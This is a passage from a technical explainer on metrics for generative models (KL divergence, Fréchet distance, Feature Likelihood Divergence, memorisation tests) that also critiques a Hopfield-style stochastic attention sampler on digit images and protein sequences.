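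Using held-out photographs as the reference removes this advantage but doesn't reveal the copying. The training set is a sample of real data, so a generator that returned each training photograph exactly once would have the same expected density and coverage as a perfect one. In *LineageFlow*, the held-out proteins formed the most clusters and were also the most similar to the training sequences, so varied outputs can still be close to the training data. A sampler that starts each run from a different training example can also get its diversity from those starting points.

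## Do the outputs match the real data as a whole?

A generator's outputs can also be scored as a whole by summarizing the outputs and the real data in the same way and measuring how far apart the two summaries are. For proteins, DNA and text, the simplest summary is a list of letter frequencies.

### Composition divergence

Composition divergence is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the real letter frequencies p to the generated frequencies q:

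D(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a))

The sum runs over every letter a in the alphabet, and natural logarithms give a result in nats. Here is the calculation for an alphabet of three letters:

| Letter | Real p | Generated q | log(p/q) | p · log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.112 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.288 | −0.086 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The divergence totals about 0.025 nats, so a typical real letter is about 2.5% less probable under the generated frequencies than under the real ones. It is zero only if all the frequencies agree.

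The divergence from generated to real is 0.026 here, so the direction hardly matters when the frequencies are this close. It matters when one side lacks a letter. If the generated frequencies are (0.6, 0.4, 0), the divergence from real to generated is infinite, while the reverse is 0.22. If instead 1% of the generated letters are a symbol that never appears in the real data, and the others keep their proportions, the divergence from real to generated is only 0.01. The divergence from real to generated, which Alswaidan and Varner use for proteins, therefore penalizes missing letters heavily and spurious ones lightly.

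A letter that occurs in the real data may be missing from the outputs by chance, which would make the divergence infinite. To avoid this, *Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) adds a small constant c to every generated count before computing frequencies. The choice of c can largely determine the score. Suppose 100 generated letters contain 60 As, 40 Bs and no Cs. The divergence from the real frequencies above is 0.44 with c = 1 and 0.88 with c = 0.1. Generating more outputs helps, but Bu and colleagues prove that no method is reliable for every pair of distributions, because a letter can always be too rare for the sample to give a good estimate of its frequency.

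Even a perfect generator rarely scores zero, because the real letters are themselves a sample. An appendix to *Two-dimensional Parallel Tempering for Constrained Optimization* (2025) derives the expected divergence between a sample and its own source, which is about

(k − 1) / 2t

for k letters in the alphabet and t independent letters in the sample. With three letters in the alphabet and 40 real letters, this comes to 0.025, the same as in the worked example. With 10,000 real letters it is 0.0001, so the same score of 0.025 would then be clear evidence of a mismatch. If the generated frequencies also come from a limited sample, that sample adds a similar amount. Correlated letters raise the figure further: if ten letters carry only as much information as one independent letter, it is ten times as large. An evaluator can measure this baseline by computing the divergence between two sets of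 real data of the same sizes.

### What letter counts miss

Shuffling the letters within each sequence doesn't change the composition divergence. MKTAYIAK and AKIYKTMA have the same letters, but a protein with the second sequence would probably not fold like the first.

A stricter check computes the divergence separately at each position of aligned sequences and averages the results. This detects shuffling but needs far more data. Alswaidan and Varner's 150 outputs of 71 letters contain more than 10,000 letters but only 150 at each position, so zero counts are common. If every letter found in the real sequences at a position appeared there at least once among the 150 outputs, the divergence at that position could not exceed log 150, or about 5.0. One of their baselines averaged 10.0, so some letters must have been missing, and the value depends heavily on how the program treats zero counts.

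Separate positions can also look right while their combinations are wrong. Suppose two positions touch in the folded protein, and one must hold K, which has a positive charge, while the other holds E, which has a negative charge. Half the real family has KE at these positions and half has EK. Mutual information measures how much the letter at position i reveals about the letter at position j:

MI(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) · log(p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)))

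Here p(a, b) is the share of sequences with letter a at position i and letter b at position j. The table compares the real family with three generators.

| Source | Composition divergence | Mean KL per position | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real family: half KE, half EK | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% KE, 20% EK | 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| K or E at random in each position | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half KK, half EE | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

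The last generator matches the real family on all three measures, yet every output pairs two charges of the same sign. Mutual information shows that two positions are linked but not which letters occur together.

To summarise a whole protein, evaluators compute the mutual information between every pair of positions, once in the real sequences and once in the outputs, and correlate the two lists. Correlation ignores scale, so a generator that halved every value would still score 1. Small families are also a problem because even independent positions appear linked in a small sample. For example, if two independent positions each use five letters, their estimated mutual information in 68 sequences averages about 0.12 nats.

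Varner (2026), in *Training-Free Generation of Protein Sequences from Small Family Alignments via Stochastic Attention*, found a case in which the outputs matched the real data's composition but not the links between positions. The sampler kept composition divergence at or below 0.06 in all eight protein families. The correlation of mutual information was between 0.53 and 0.92 in seven of them but only 0.05 in the eighth, the protein kinases, which had 37 sequences of 262 positions. Varner attributes the low correlation to outputs that stayed close to the family's most common letters and so varied too little to show any links.

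Varner rules out a shortage of data because a Potts model, which explicitly fits the link between every pair of positions, reached 0.95 on the same 37 sequences. This argument is weaker than it looks because the Potts model's outputs stayed near the stored sequences, with a novelty of 0.22 in this family against 0.48 for the sampler. Near-copies reproduce the links in those 37 sequences, including any that arose by chance.

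### The Fréchet distance

Images have no letters to count, so evaluators summarise their embeddings instead. The Fréchet distance compares the mean and covariance of the real embeddings (μᵣ, Σᵣ) with those of the generated ones (μ_g, Σ_g):

FD = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(Σᵣ Σ_g)^(1/2))

A covariance matrix shows how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For one-coordinate embeddings, the formula reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the real embeddings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8, the distance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

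The distance depends only on the mean and covariance of the embeddings. Suppose half the real embeddings lie at −1 and half at +1, so their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. A generator whose outputs follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation has a distance of zero, even though 68% of its outputs fall between −1 and +1, where there are no real examples.

Borji describes a shortcut that computes the distance 25 to 500 times faster, which makes it practical to use as a training objective. A low distance would then be weak evidence of quality, because the model was trained to minimize it.

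### The classifier two-sample test

An evaluator can also let a program find the differences. The classifier two-sample test has three steps:

1. Mix equal numbers of real examples and outputs, and label each one.
2. Train a classifier on part of the mixture to predict the labels.
3. Measure its accuracy on the rest.

An accuracy of 50% means the classifier can't distinguish the generated outputs from the real data. For the protein generators in the table above, the best possible classifier would reach 65% on the 80/20 generator, 75% on the random one and 100% on the one that produces only KK and EE, even though that one matched the family on all the other measures. A result near 50% may also mean the classifier is too weak or has too little data. With 2,000 test examples, chance moves the accuracy by about one percentage point.

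Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, recommend the nearest-neighbour test, which needs no training. They tested four adversarial networks, using 2,000 outputs and 2,000 held-out images for each. The test's accuracy ranged from 81% to 92%, compared with 49.9% for two sets of real images, so the outputs of all four networks were far from the real distribution.

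They also report accuracy separately for real and generated images. For one network, it was 76% on the real images and 89% on the generated ones. Most outputs therefore had another output as their nearest neighbour, which suggests that the outputs were bunched together.

### Why a copier passes

As with density and coverage, replay scores well because the training set is itself a sample of real data, and it scores best when the training set is also the reference. Against 40 real letters from the three-letter alphabet, a perfect generator has an average divergence of 0.025, while one that returns those same 40 letters has a divergence of zero.

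Xu and colleagues looked for copying by computing each score twice, once against the training set and once against held-out images. When they mixed training images into a set of real images, the gap between the two scores grew for every measure except two that rely on a classifier's predicted labels. They then trained two adversarial networks on 10, 2,000 or about 180,000 photographs of faces. Only the networks trained on 10 photographs showed a gap.

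Comparing a generator with held-out data is not enough if the score itself favours replay. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, compared an adversarial network trained on CIFAR-10 with a generator that replayed the training set. Lower is better for all four scores:

| Score | Adversarial network | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance to training images | 38.6 | 0.51 |
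| Fréchet distance to test images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| Neural network divergence, training images | 12.8 | 0.0002 |
| Neural network divergence, test images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

Replay easily had the best Fréchet distance, even against test images it had never stored. For the score in the last two rows, which is much like the classifier test, Gulrajani and colleagues train a new network to separate real images from 25 million outputs and measure how well it succeeds. By this score, replay did worse than the adversarial network on the test images because it keeps returning the same images, which the new network can learn to recognise.

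The number of outputs matters because a small sample from a generator that only stores real examples may contain no repeats. If a score settles with m outputs, a generator that stores m² real examples gets nearly the same score as the real distribution. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, m is about 224. About 60% of the time, 224 random draws from the 50,000 contain no repeat, and the sample then looks like any other sample of real images. Gulrajani and colleagues also counted how many ImageNet pictures a generator would have to store to beat a trained adversarial network. It would need 1,024 by Fréchet distance and more than a million by their own score.

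Their score is also biased. On CIFAR-10, only the adversarial network scored better than replay, and two other kinds of generator scored worse. An adversarial network learns by trying to fool a network much like the one that computes the score, which may explain its better score.

In Alswaidan and Varner's protein experiment, replay did not produce true copies, since the replayed sequences matched their closest stored sequence at only 64% of positions. The program stored the proteins in a compressed form, and converting them back to letters probably changed them. So although replay had a higher composition divergence than their sampler, 0.143 against 0.060, this does not contradict the rule that copiers pass.

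The Fréchet distance remained common after these warnings, but some researchers have tried to build a penalty for copying into the score.

### The memorisation-informed Fréchet distance

*On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Raffel and Lin, 2021) describes a contest on the website Kaggle in which 924 teams trained generators on 20,579 photographs of dogs. The organisers expected some teams to submit copies, so they multiplied the Fréchet distance by a penalty. The penalty depends on s, the average novelty score of the outputs, which is computed on embeddings and ignores the sign of the cosine.

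If s is below a threshold τ, the penalty is 1/(s + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Otherwise the penalty is 1. With τ = 0.1, a generator with a Fréchet distance of 4 and an s of 0.05 gets a score of about 80.

Because s is an average, the penalty can miss partial copying. If original outputs have an average novelty of 0.3, more than two-thirds of the outputs must be exact copies before s falls below 0.1. The penalty also jumps at the threshold, from 1 to about 10 in this example. It multiplies the Fréchet distance, so it has no effect when a generator returns the whole reference set, because the distance is then zero. This did not arise in the contest, where each entry contained 10,000 images, fewer than half as many as the training set.

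The organisers checked the code of the 1,000 best entries by hand. Some teams had submitted cropped or blended training images. Others had trained a network to reproduce the training set but made it look like an adversarial network. Some had passed the photographs through a compressing network, which altered them just enough to avoid the penalty. The penalty cut review time to about a fifth, and teams could appeal against it.

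Among the 500 entries that the organisers judged legitimate, the Fréchet distance and s correlated above 0.95. Bai and colleagues conclude that popular generators often memorise training images unintentionally. The correlation alone doesn't show this, because better images are closer to all real images, including the training set. They reply that the correlation persisted among the top 100 entries, which people could barely tell apart by quality. A comparison with held-out photographs would have tested the claim more directly.

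The contest also showed that the choice of embedding can change which entries score best. The organisers used one image network for the public ranking and another for the final one. The two sets of Fréchet distances agreed closely overall, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but only one entry was in the top five on both. Bai and colleagues recommend their penalised score for screening contest entries, not as a general replacement for the Fréchet distance.

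### Feature Likelihood Divergence

A score published in 2023 by Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, makes copying lower the likelihood of held-out data. It resembles the KDE, but it puts the hills over the outputs instead of the training examples and gives each hill its own width:

1. Embed the training examples, held-out examples and outputs.
2. Place a Gaussian hill over each output.
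3. Adjust the widths of the hills to make the training examples as probable as possible.
4. Compute the likelihood of the held-out examples under the finished hills.

The score is

FLD = −(100/d) · log p(held-out examples | outputs) − C

where d is the number of dimensions in the embedding and C is a constant that makes the score zero for a perfect generator. Lower is better.

Copying affects the score through step 3. Suppose an output in the plane lies 0.01 from one training point and far from all the others. The hill width that makes that training point most probable is 0.01/√2, or about 0.007. At a held-out point 0.05 from the output, the hill has fallen to about one seventy-billionth of its peak. A copy therefore adds almost nothing to the likelihood of held-out data, while an original output gets a wider hill that covers the real examples around it.

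Jiralerspong and colleagues tested this on the "moons" with a KDE, reducing its width from 10 to 0.0001. FLD fell and then rose again as the outputs turned into copies, while the Fréchet distance to held-out points stayed low. They then took CIFAR-10 images from PFGM++, a generator related to diffusion models, altered them and the training images in the same way, and gradually replaced the generated images with training ones. To detect copying, they used FLD on training examples minus FLD on held-out ones, which is negative for an overfitted generator. This difference revealed the copying under every alteration, though only weakly under the heaviest ones. The three-sample test missed the copying under the heaviest alterations and detected it under the others only when copies made up a large share of the images.

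FLD was also less sensitive than the Fréchet distance to trivial changes. Light blurring or high-quality JPEG compression, which people can hardly see, was enough to give PFGM++ a worse Fréchet distance than a weaker generator.

The table gives their results for four CIFAR-10 generators.

| Generator | FLD | Training FLD minus held-out FLD | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-Deep | 9.28 | −0.05 | 203.9 |
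| MHGAN | 8.84 | −0.01 | 231.4 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 5.58 | −0.23 | 109.4 |
| PFGM++ | 4.58 | −0.35 | 80.5 |

The generator with the best score is also the most overfitted. Jiralerspong and colleagues call this overfitting benign because the generator also scores well on held-out images. But when they ranked its outputs by how tightly the Gaussian centered on each one concentrated on a training image, they still found near-copies one percent of the way down the list.

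### What one number hides

A contest needs a ranking, and a single score can keep trivial models from winning. A model that outputs noise has excellent novelty and diversity, and one that replays its training data has excellent fidelity, but both have a poor FLD.

However, different faults can produce the same total. In the example with τ = 0.1, a generator that copies and has a Fréchet distance of 4 gets about the same score as one that doesn't copy but makes poor images, with a distance of 80. Someone who sees only the two scores can't tell which generator has which fault.

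A combined score also fixes how much each fault counts. When Jiralerspong and colleagues varied the faults two at a time, FLD responded most to poor fidelity, less to low diversity and least to copying, unless every output was a copy. They defend this order by arguing that bad images are useless however new they are, that a user can delete repeated ones, and that a generator that sometimes copies can still produce new images. Their order is reasonable for an illustrator, but a hospital may care more about one reproduced patient record than about a thousand blurred ones.

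The formula shows why copying has little effect on FLD. If 1% of the outputs become copies and the other hills keep their widths, the likelihood of each held-out example falls by at most about 1%. In an embedding with 1,000 dimensions, that raises FLD by at most about 0.001, while the best two generators in the table differ by one point. Jiralerspong and colleagues' method also provides the gap between training and held-out scores and a ranking of the likeliest copies. An evaluator who cares about copying can report both alongside the total.

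## What does temperature do to the scores in a sampler that can be solved exactly?

Stochastic attention, the sampler that Alswaidan and Varner tested on handwritten digits, draws from a distribution with a short formula. Its novelty and diversity scores at different temperatures can therefore be calculated without running the sampler, then compared with the published scores. With most generators, the only way to find out how temperature affects these scores is to run the generator and measure them.

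### How the sampler works

The sampler stores K examples m₁ to m_K, each scaled to length 1. It gives every point ξ the energy

E(ξ) = ½‖ξ‖² − (1/β) · log Σₖ exp(β mₖ·ξ)

The first term keeps ξ from drifting far from the origin, and the second lowers the energy where ξ resembles a stored example. When β is large, the most similar example dominates the sum, and the energy has a local minimum of −½ at each stored example.

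The formula comes from Hopfield networks, a model of memory in which stored patterns are the low points of an energy. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) reviews how the model developed. The classical version squares the similarity between the current state and each pattern. In 2016, Krotov and Hopfield used higher powers, which let the network store more patterns. In 2017, Demircigil and colleagues used an exponential, which makes the capacity grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

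To draw an output, the sampler starts near a stored example and repeats this update thousands of times:

ξ ← (1 − α) ξ + α Σₖ pₖ mₖ + √(2α/β) ε

Here α is a small step size, usually 0.01, and ε is a list of fresh random numbers drawn from the bell curve. The weights pₖ are proportional to exp(β mₖ·ξ) and add up to 1. The method is named after the attention step in transformers, the networks behind current language models, which uses the same weighted average.

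Suppose the stored examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the state is (0.8, 0.6) and β is 10. The similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 and the weighted average is (0.88, 0.12). With α = 0.01, the state moves one hundredth of the way toward that average, to about (0.801, 0.595), and then receives noise with standard deviation 0.045. A higher β gives the closest example more of the weight and reduces the noise.

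Alswaidan and Varner use the entropy of the weights to locate the change from recall to generation. At β = 0 all K examples have the same weight, so the entropy is log K. The entropy falls towards zero as β rises, and β* is the point where it falls fastest. For random examples in d dimensions, β* is about √d, or 28 for images of 784 pixels. For real images of the digit 3, they measured a β* of 9 with 100 stored images and 18 with 3,500. Varner (2026), in *Conditioning Protein Generation via Hopfield Pattern Multiplicity*, picks a slightly different point on the entropy curve and describes it as a convention for choosing a reproducible setting, not a physical transition.

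### The scores on handwritten digits

For each digit they tested, Alswaidan and Varner stored 100 images and ran 30 chains, each starting from a slightly noisy copy of a different one. A chain ran for 5,000 steps and supplied five of the 150 outputs. The results for the digit 8 were:

| β | Novelty | Diversity | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.152 | 0.557 | Recognisable 8s, close to individual stored images |
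| 200 | 0.547 | 0.872 | Intermediate |
| 50 | 0.753 | 0.965 | Losing the shape of a digit |
| 10 | 0.870 | 0.992 | Essentially noise |

Both scores rise all the way down the table while the images get worse. The comparison with other generators on the digit 3 has the same pattern when its rows are sorted by novelty.

| Generator | Novelty | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.000 | 0.459 |
| Stored image plus faint noise | 0.004 | 0.450 |
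| Stochastic attention, β = 2000 | 0.152 | 0.600 |
| Gaussian mixture fitted to compressed images | 0.198 | 0.419 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.214 | 0.441 |
| Stochastic attention, β = 200 | 0.548 | 0.885 |
| Diffusion model | 0.938 | 0.991 |
| Pure noise | 0.943 | 1.000 |

The diffusion model's training error stalled at about 0.86, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero. Alswaidan and Varner attribute the failure to having too few images, but using 3,500 images did not help either, and they acknowledge that a network designed for images would probably do better. The model also had only 5,000 training updates, while Bonnaire and colleagues' diffusion models needed about 100,000.

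### The distribution is a kernel density estimate

A sampler of this kind visits each point with probability proportional to exp(−βE), apart from small errors due to the finite step size. Multiplying the energy by −β and taking the exponential removes the logarithm:

exp(−βE(ξ)) = Σₖ exp(−(β/2)‖ξ‖² + β mₖ·ξ)

The squared distance from ξ to an example is ‖ξ‖² − 2mₖ·ξ + ‖mₖ‖², and ‖mₖ‖² is 1 because the examples have unit length. Each exponent is therefore −(β/2)‖ξ − mₖ‖² plus a constant β/2 that is the same for every example, so

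exp(−βE(ξ)) = e^(β/2) · Σₖ exp(−(β/2)‖ξ − mₖ‖²)

Each term is a Gaussian centered on one stored example, with variance 1/β, and all the terms have equal weight. This is the KDE from the first section with σ = 1/√β. The β values of 2000, 200, 50 and 10 correspond to σ values of 0.022, 0.071, 0.141 and 0.316.

Varner's companion paper proves the same result and shows that running a chain is unnecessary, since picking a stored example at random and adding Gaussian noise of width 1/√β gives an exact sample in one step. To check this on a protein family, Varner compared 1,640 of these direct samples with 1,640 outputs of the step-by-step sampler at each of three settings. After conversion to protein sequences, the KL divergence between their amino acid compositions was at most 0.00014.

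The link between this energy and Gaussian mixtures predates the sampler. *Identifying Stochastic Dynamics from Non-Sequential Data (DyNoSeD)* (2025) derives the Hopfield energy from a mixture that gives longer examples more weight, and *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) writes a widely used form of the energy directly in terms of squared distances to the stored patterns. The examples here all have the same length. If their lengths differed, each would have a weight proportional to exp(β‖mₖ‖²/2). At β = 200, an example of length 1.05 would have about 28,000 times the weight of one of length 1, and the sampler would almost never visit the shorter one.

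### Calculating the scores

Because the outputs follow a KDE, the earlier estimate of novelty from the noise width applies. With σ = 1/√β it becomes

novelty ≈ 1 − 1/√(1 + d/β)

For diversity, let c be the average cosine similarity between stored images, which is one minus the replay score. Two outputs with different sources share only what those sources share, and the noise raises the squared length of each to about 1 + d/β, so

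diversity ≈ 1 − c/(1 + d/β)

The two formulas give values very close to the published ones when d = 784 and c is 0.54 for the digit 3 and 0.58 for the digit 8.

| Digit | β | Novelty, calculated | Novelty, reported | Diversity, calculated | Diversity, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2000 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.584 | 0.557 |
| 3 | 1000 | 0.251 | 0.251 | 0.697 | 0.687 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.376 | 0.375 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
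| 8 | 200 | 0.549 | 0.547 | 0.882 | 0.872 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.755 | 0.753 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.888 | 0.870 | 0.993 | 0.992 |

The largest error in novelty is at β = 10. The noise there is so strong that the output often resembles another stored image, by chance, more than it resembles its source, and the novelty score uses the highest similarity. The diversity error at β = 2000 probably arises because the 30 chains covered only 30 of the 100 images.

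The novelty formula depends only on the dimension and the temperature, both of which the experimenter knows before drawing any outputs. It should therefore give the same result for every digit and any number of stored images, and the experimental results were nearly identical. At β = 2000, novelty was 0.153 for the digit 1 and 0.152 for the digits 3 and 8. At β = 200, it was 0.547 with 100 stored images and 0.548 with 500 or 1,000.

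The same reasoning applies to a third score that Alswaidan and Varner report, the average energy, which they use to judge whether outputs are still near the stored images. For outputs close to one example, the average energy is about d/(2β) − ½. This gives −0.304 at β = 2000 and 1.46 at β = 200, and they report −0.303 and 1.467. They count outputs with negative energy as lying on the "memory manifold". The average given by the formula crosses zero at β = d, so this criterion too depends only on the strength of the noise.

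### The noise baseline was too quiet

Alswaidan and Varner compared their sampler with stored images plus noise, but they used much less noise than the sampler accumulates. They added noise of width √(2α/β), the amount the sampler adds in a single step. At β = 2000 this is 0.003, while the noise the sampler accumulates over many steps has a width of 0.022. The row for this comparison, with a novelty of 0.004, therefore doesn't show that noise alone achieves nothing.

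The accumulation is easy to follow near a single stored example. Each step multiplies the distance from the example by 1 − α and adds new noise with variance 2α/β. The variance v stops changing when v = (1 − α)²v + 2α/β, which gives

v = 1 / (β(1 − α/2))

For α = 0.01, this variance is half a percent above 1/β and about 50 times the variance of one step. If the baseline had used noise of the full width, it would have scored 0.152 for novelty and about 0.61 for diversity, matching the sampler's scores to within the errors in the table.

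The formula for v also explains the results of an experiment on step size. At β = 2000, Alswaidan and Varner raised α from 0.01 to 0.5, and novelty rose from 0.152 to 0.189. Replacing 1/β with v gives 0.159 at α = 0.1, 0.165 at α = 0.2 and 0.190 at α = 0.5, compared with their 0.158, 0.165 and 0.189. Novelty rose because the larger step left slightly more noise on the images, not because the images became more inventive.

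Another of their checks compares the sampler with a version that removes the step-size error by accepting or rejecting each step. The two agree closely (0.152 against 0.151 for novelty at β = 2000). This is good evidence that the simpler sampler is accurate, but it is no evidence about the quality of the outputs, because both samplers target the same KDE.

### One chain or thirty

Diversity also depends on where the chains start. Alswaidan and Varner ran a single chain for 50,000 steps from one stored image of a 3 and kept 400 outputs. At β = 2000 the chain stayed near its starting image, and its diversity was 0.282, compared with 0.600 for the 30 chains. They conclude that the difference of 0.318 came from the choice of starting points.

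In the formula, c = 1 if all the outputs have the same source, so diversity is 1 − 1/(1 + d/β). If a chain has had time to visit all the stored images, c = 0.54.

| β | One chain, reported | Calculated, one source | Calculated, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.611 |
| 200 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.890 |
| 50 | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.968 |

At β = 2000, even the 0.282 is just noise around a single picture. The β = 200 row matters most, because Alswaidan and Varner take its diversity score of 0.796 as proof that the chain was moving between images. They report that it crossed to another image within about 5,000 steps and visited several. But a chain that stayed with one image would have scored 0.797, so the score is not evidence of movement. The chain may still have moved, but if so, it must have spent nearly all its time with one image or a few very similar ones. At β = 50,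 the reported score matches that of a chain that visits many images, and another chain at that setting was near five different stored 3s in snapshots.

### Is β = 200 genuine generation?

Alswaidan and Varner call β = 200 the generation regime. Outputs there have a similarity of about 0.45 to the closest stored image. They interpret this to mean that the outputs lie roughly halfway between stored patterns, in "a regime of genuine interpolation". They describe the pictures of 3s as blurry but recognisable, and they expected the objection that high scores might come from noise.

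As a control, they took the mean and variance of each of the 784 pixels across the 150 outputs, then drew new images pixel by pixel from Gaussians with those values. The control images had a similarity of only 0.33 to the closest stored 3, and pure noise scored 0.06. The control images looked like static, while the sampler's outputs showed faint curved strokes.

This result is correct and does not conflict with the calculation. The mean of the 150 outputs is a blurred average of many 3s, so the control images are noisy copies of that average, while the sampler makes noisy copies of individual 3s. The average 3 is less similar to any particular 3 than that 3 is to itself. A control image's similarity to a typical stored 3 should be about 0.54/√4.92, or 0.24, and taking the best match among 100 raises this to around 0.33. The experiment rules out that the sampler's outputs are noise around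 an average, but not that they are noise around stored images. A control made by adding noise to stored images would have scored 0.45, because it would have had the same distribution as the sampler's outputs.

Interpolation would also produce different scores. Averaging two stored 3s with a typical similarity of 0.54 gives an image with a similarity of 0.88 to each of them and a novelty of only 0.12. Alswaidan and Varner tested random blends of all 100 stored images, which had a novelty of 0.097 for the digit 1 and 0.099 for the digit 8. Blending images of one digit therefore gives low novelty and can't explain a novelty of 0.55.

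Part of the confusion comes from using a single quantity to measure both novelty and fidelity, since similarity to the closest stored image is one minus the novelty score. The paper presents the sampler's high novelty at β = 200 as an advantage over the variational autoencoder, and its high similarity at β = 2000 (0.848 against 0.830 for the best autoencoder) as an advantage in fidelity. In the noise control, a similarity of 0.45 counts as better than 0.33, so lower novelty is better there. One number cannot support both claims unless something else fixes how much novelty is desirable.

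The paper also uses the labels "retrieval" and "generation" inconsistently. In an experiment with up to 3,500 stored 3s, it sets β to five times β* and calls this retrieval. With 100 images that is β = 45, a noisier setting than the one at which 8s were losing their shape. Yet it counts β = 200, more than twenty times β*, as generation. In the same experiment, similarity to the closest stored image rose from 0.237 to 0.327 as the number of images grew, which the paper attributes to denser coverage of the possible 3s. But β also rose from 45 to 90, and the formula gives 0.233 and 0.321 from that change alone.

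The entropy measures uncertainty about which stored example produced the current state, because the weight pₖ is the probability that example k was the source. Around β*, the noise is strong enough to hide which image an output came from, but at β = 200 every output can be traced to its source. Two typical stored 3s are 0.96 apart, so the noise would have to move an output 6.8 standard deviations in one particular direction to pass the midpoint between them, which happens less than once in a hundred billion draws.

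### What is left when the noise is removed

In two of their other experiments, Alswaidan and Varner removed the noise by replacing the state ξ with the weighted average Σₖ pₖ mₖ, which directly tests how much of the novelty is noise. In one of these, they stored portraits of 64 by 64 pixels and restricted the sampler to ten pictures of one person. After the noise was removed, the median novelty was 0.009 at β = 2, where the result is an even blend of the ten portraits, and 0.000 at β = 512, where each output was one of the stored portraits. With 4,096 pixels, the formula gives a novelty of 0.67 for the state at β = 512 before the noise is removed, so all of that novelty was noise.

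The other experiment used daily returns of 424 large American companies on 2,766 trading days. At β = 25 the reported novelty was 0.768, and the formula gives 0.764. Alswaidan and Varner measured novelty on the noisy state, but the simulated returns they compared with history came from the clean-up step and were weighted averages of real trading days. The score therefore doesn't measure whether those returns are new. They also matched history less closely than replay did. After a correction to each company's mean and spread, 64% of the companies passed a test of whether simulated and real returns follow the same distribution, compared with 99% for replay.

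At the right width, a KDE works well as a generator on the "moons", because points in the plane near the data are mostly plausible samples too. In pixel space, however, nearly every direction leads away from pictures of digits. Adding the same noise to a compressed representation and then decoding the result may produce acceptable variations, and the protein version of stochastic attention works this way.

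### What the copy tests would report

At β = 200, the ratio rule misses copies because the stored images have too much noise on them. The squared distance from an output to its source is d/β, about 3.9. The squared distance to a typical other stored 3 is about 4.8, because it also includes the squared distance between the two stored images, about 0.9. The ratio is 0.81, far above the usual threshold of 1/9. The true ratio is higher because the second-closest image is nearer than a typical one. Rescaling the output to length 1 changes the squared distances to about 1.1 and 1.5 and the ratio to 0.73.

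*Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that the rule can count an output as a copy even if it doesn't equal a training example. The noise must, however, be weak compared with the gaps between examples. For these digits, a noisy copy's ratio falls below 1/9 only when β is above about 6,800. Even at β = 2000, where the outputs closely resemble individual stored images, the ratio is about 0.3, so the rule would classify almost no outputs as copies.

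The three-sample test would make the opposite mistake to calling the outputs copies. Real images have no negative pixels, so two of them with length 1 are never more than a squared distance of 2 apart. An output at a squared distance of 3.9 from its closest stored image is farther from it than any real image of a 3, so Δ is 1, the value for pure noise. That value fairly reflects the output's quality but doesn't show where the output came from.

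Platzer and Reutterer's measure should do better. Suppose the held-out set is 100 further 3s. Noise adds the same 3.9 to the squared distance from every image, so it cancels in the comparison. The source's squared distance is still about 0.9 smaller than a typical held-out image's, with random variation of only about 0.14, so the share of outputs closer to the stored set would be close to 100%. At β = 10 the variation grows to about 0.6 and the source is no longer reliably the closest.

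### Novelty without invention

The calculation shows why novelty and diversity can't separate invention from added noise. Both scores depend on the angles between vectors, and in 784 dimensions random noise changes those angles more efficiently than any meaningful change to a digit would. Alswaidan and Varner added the control because, as they acknowledge, the two scores alone do not distinguish structured generation from noise.

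The same problem occurs with molecules. The program AddCarbon makes new but practically useless molecules by adding carbon atoms at random places to known ones. *Graph Diffusion Transformers for Multi-Conditional Molecular Generation* (2024) quotes AddCarbon's scores as 99.94% for novelty and 99.86% for uniqueness.

A KDE can be a fairer baseline than faint noise if the evaluator sets its width to match the novelty of the generator under test. To match the variational autoencoder's novelty of 0.214, the width must be 0.028. The KDE's diversity would then be about 0.67, compared with 0.441 for the autoencoder.

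## What happens to generated proteins and DNA as the temperature rises?

Noise added to a picture of a digit stays visible as noise. In a protein it can become mutations instead, because a decoder converts every output into a string of amino acids. Alswaidan and Varner tried this with the RNA recognition motif, a short segment that many RNA-binding proteins contain. They started from 68 natural sequences, aligned to 71 positions, and worked in five steps:

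1. Write each sequence as 1,420 numbers, 20 per position, with a 1 for the amino acid it has there and a 0 for the other 19.
2. Subtract the family average and keep only the 59 directions that account for 95% of the variation.
3. Scale each list of 59 numbers to length 1.
4. Run the sampler on these lists.
5. Turn each output back into 1,420 numbers, add the family average, and choose the amino acid with the highest number at each position.

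They drew 150 sequences at β = 77 and 150 at β = 8, the warmer setting. For comparison, they scored replay and a variational autoencoder trained on the same 68 sequences.

| Generator | Novelty | Identity to closest stored sequence | Composition KL | Mean KL per position | Mutual-information correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.000 | 64.4% | 0.143 | 7.52 | 0.692 |
| Sampler, β = 77 | 0.243 | 61.6% | 0.107 | 5.66 | 0.733 |
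| Sampler, β = 8 | 0.623 | 53.8% | 0.060 | 2.92 | 0.871 |
| Autoencoder | 0.621 | 53.2% | 0.416 | 9.99 | 0.525 |

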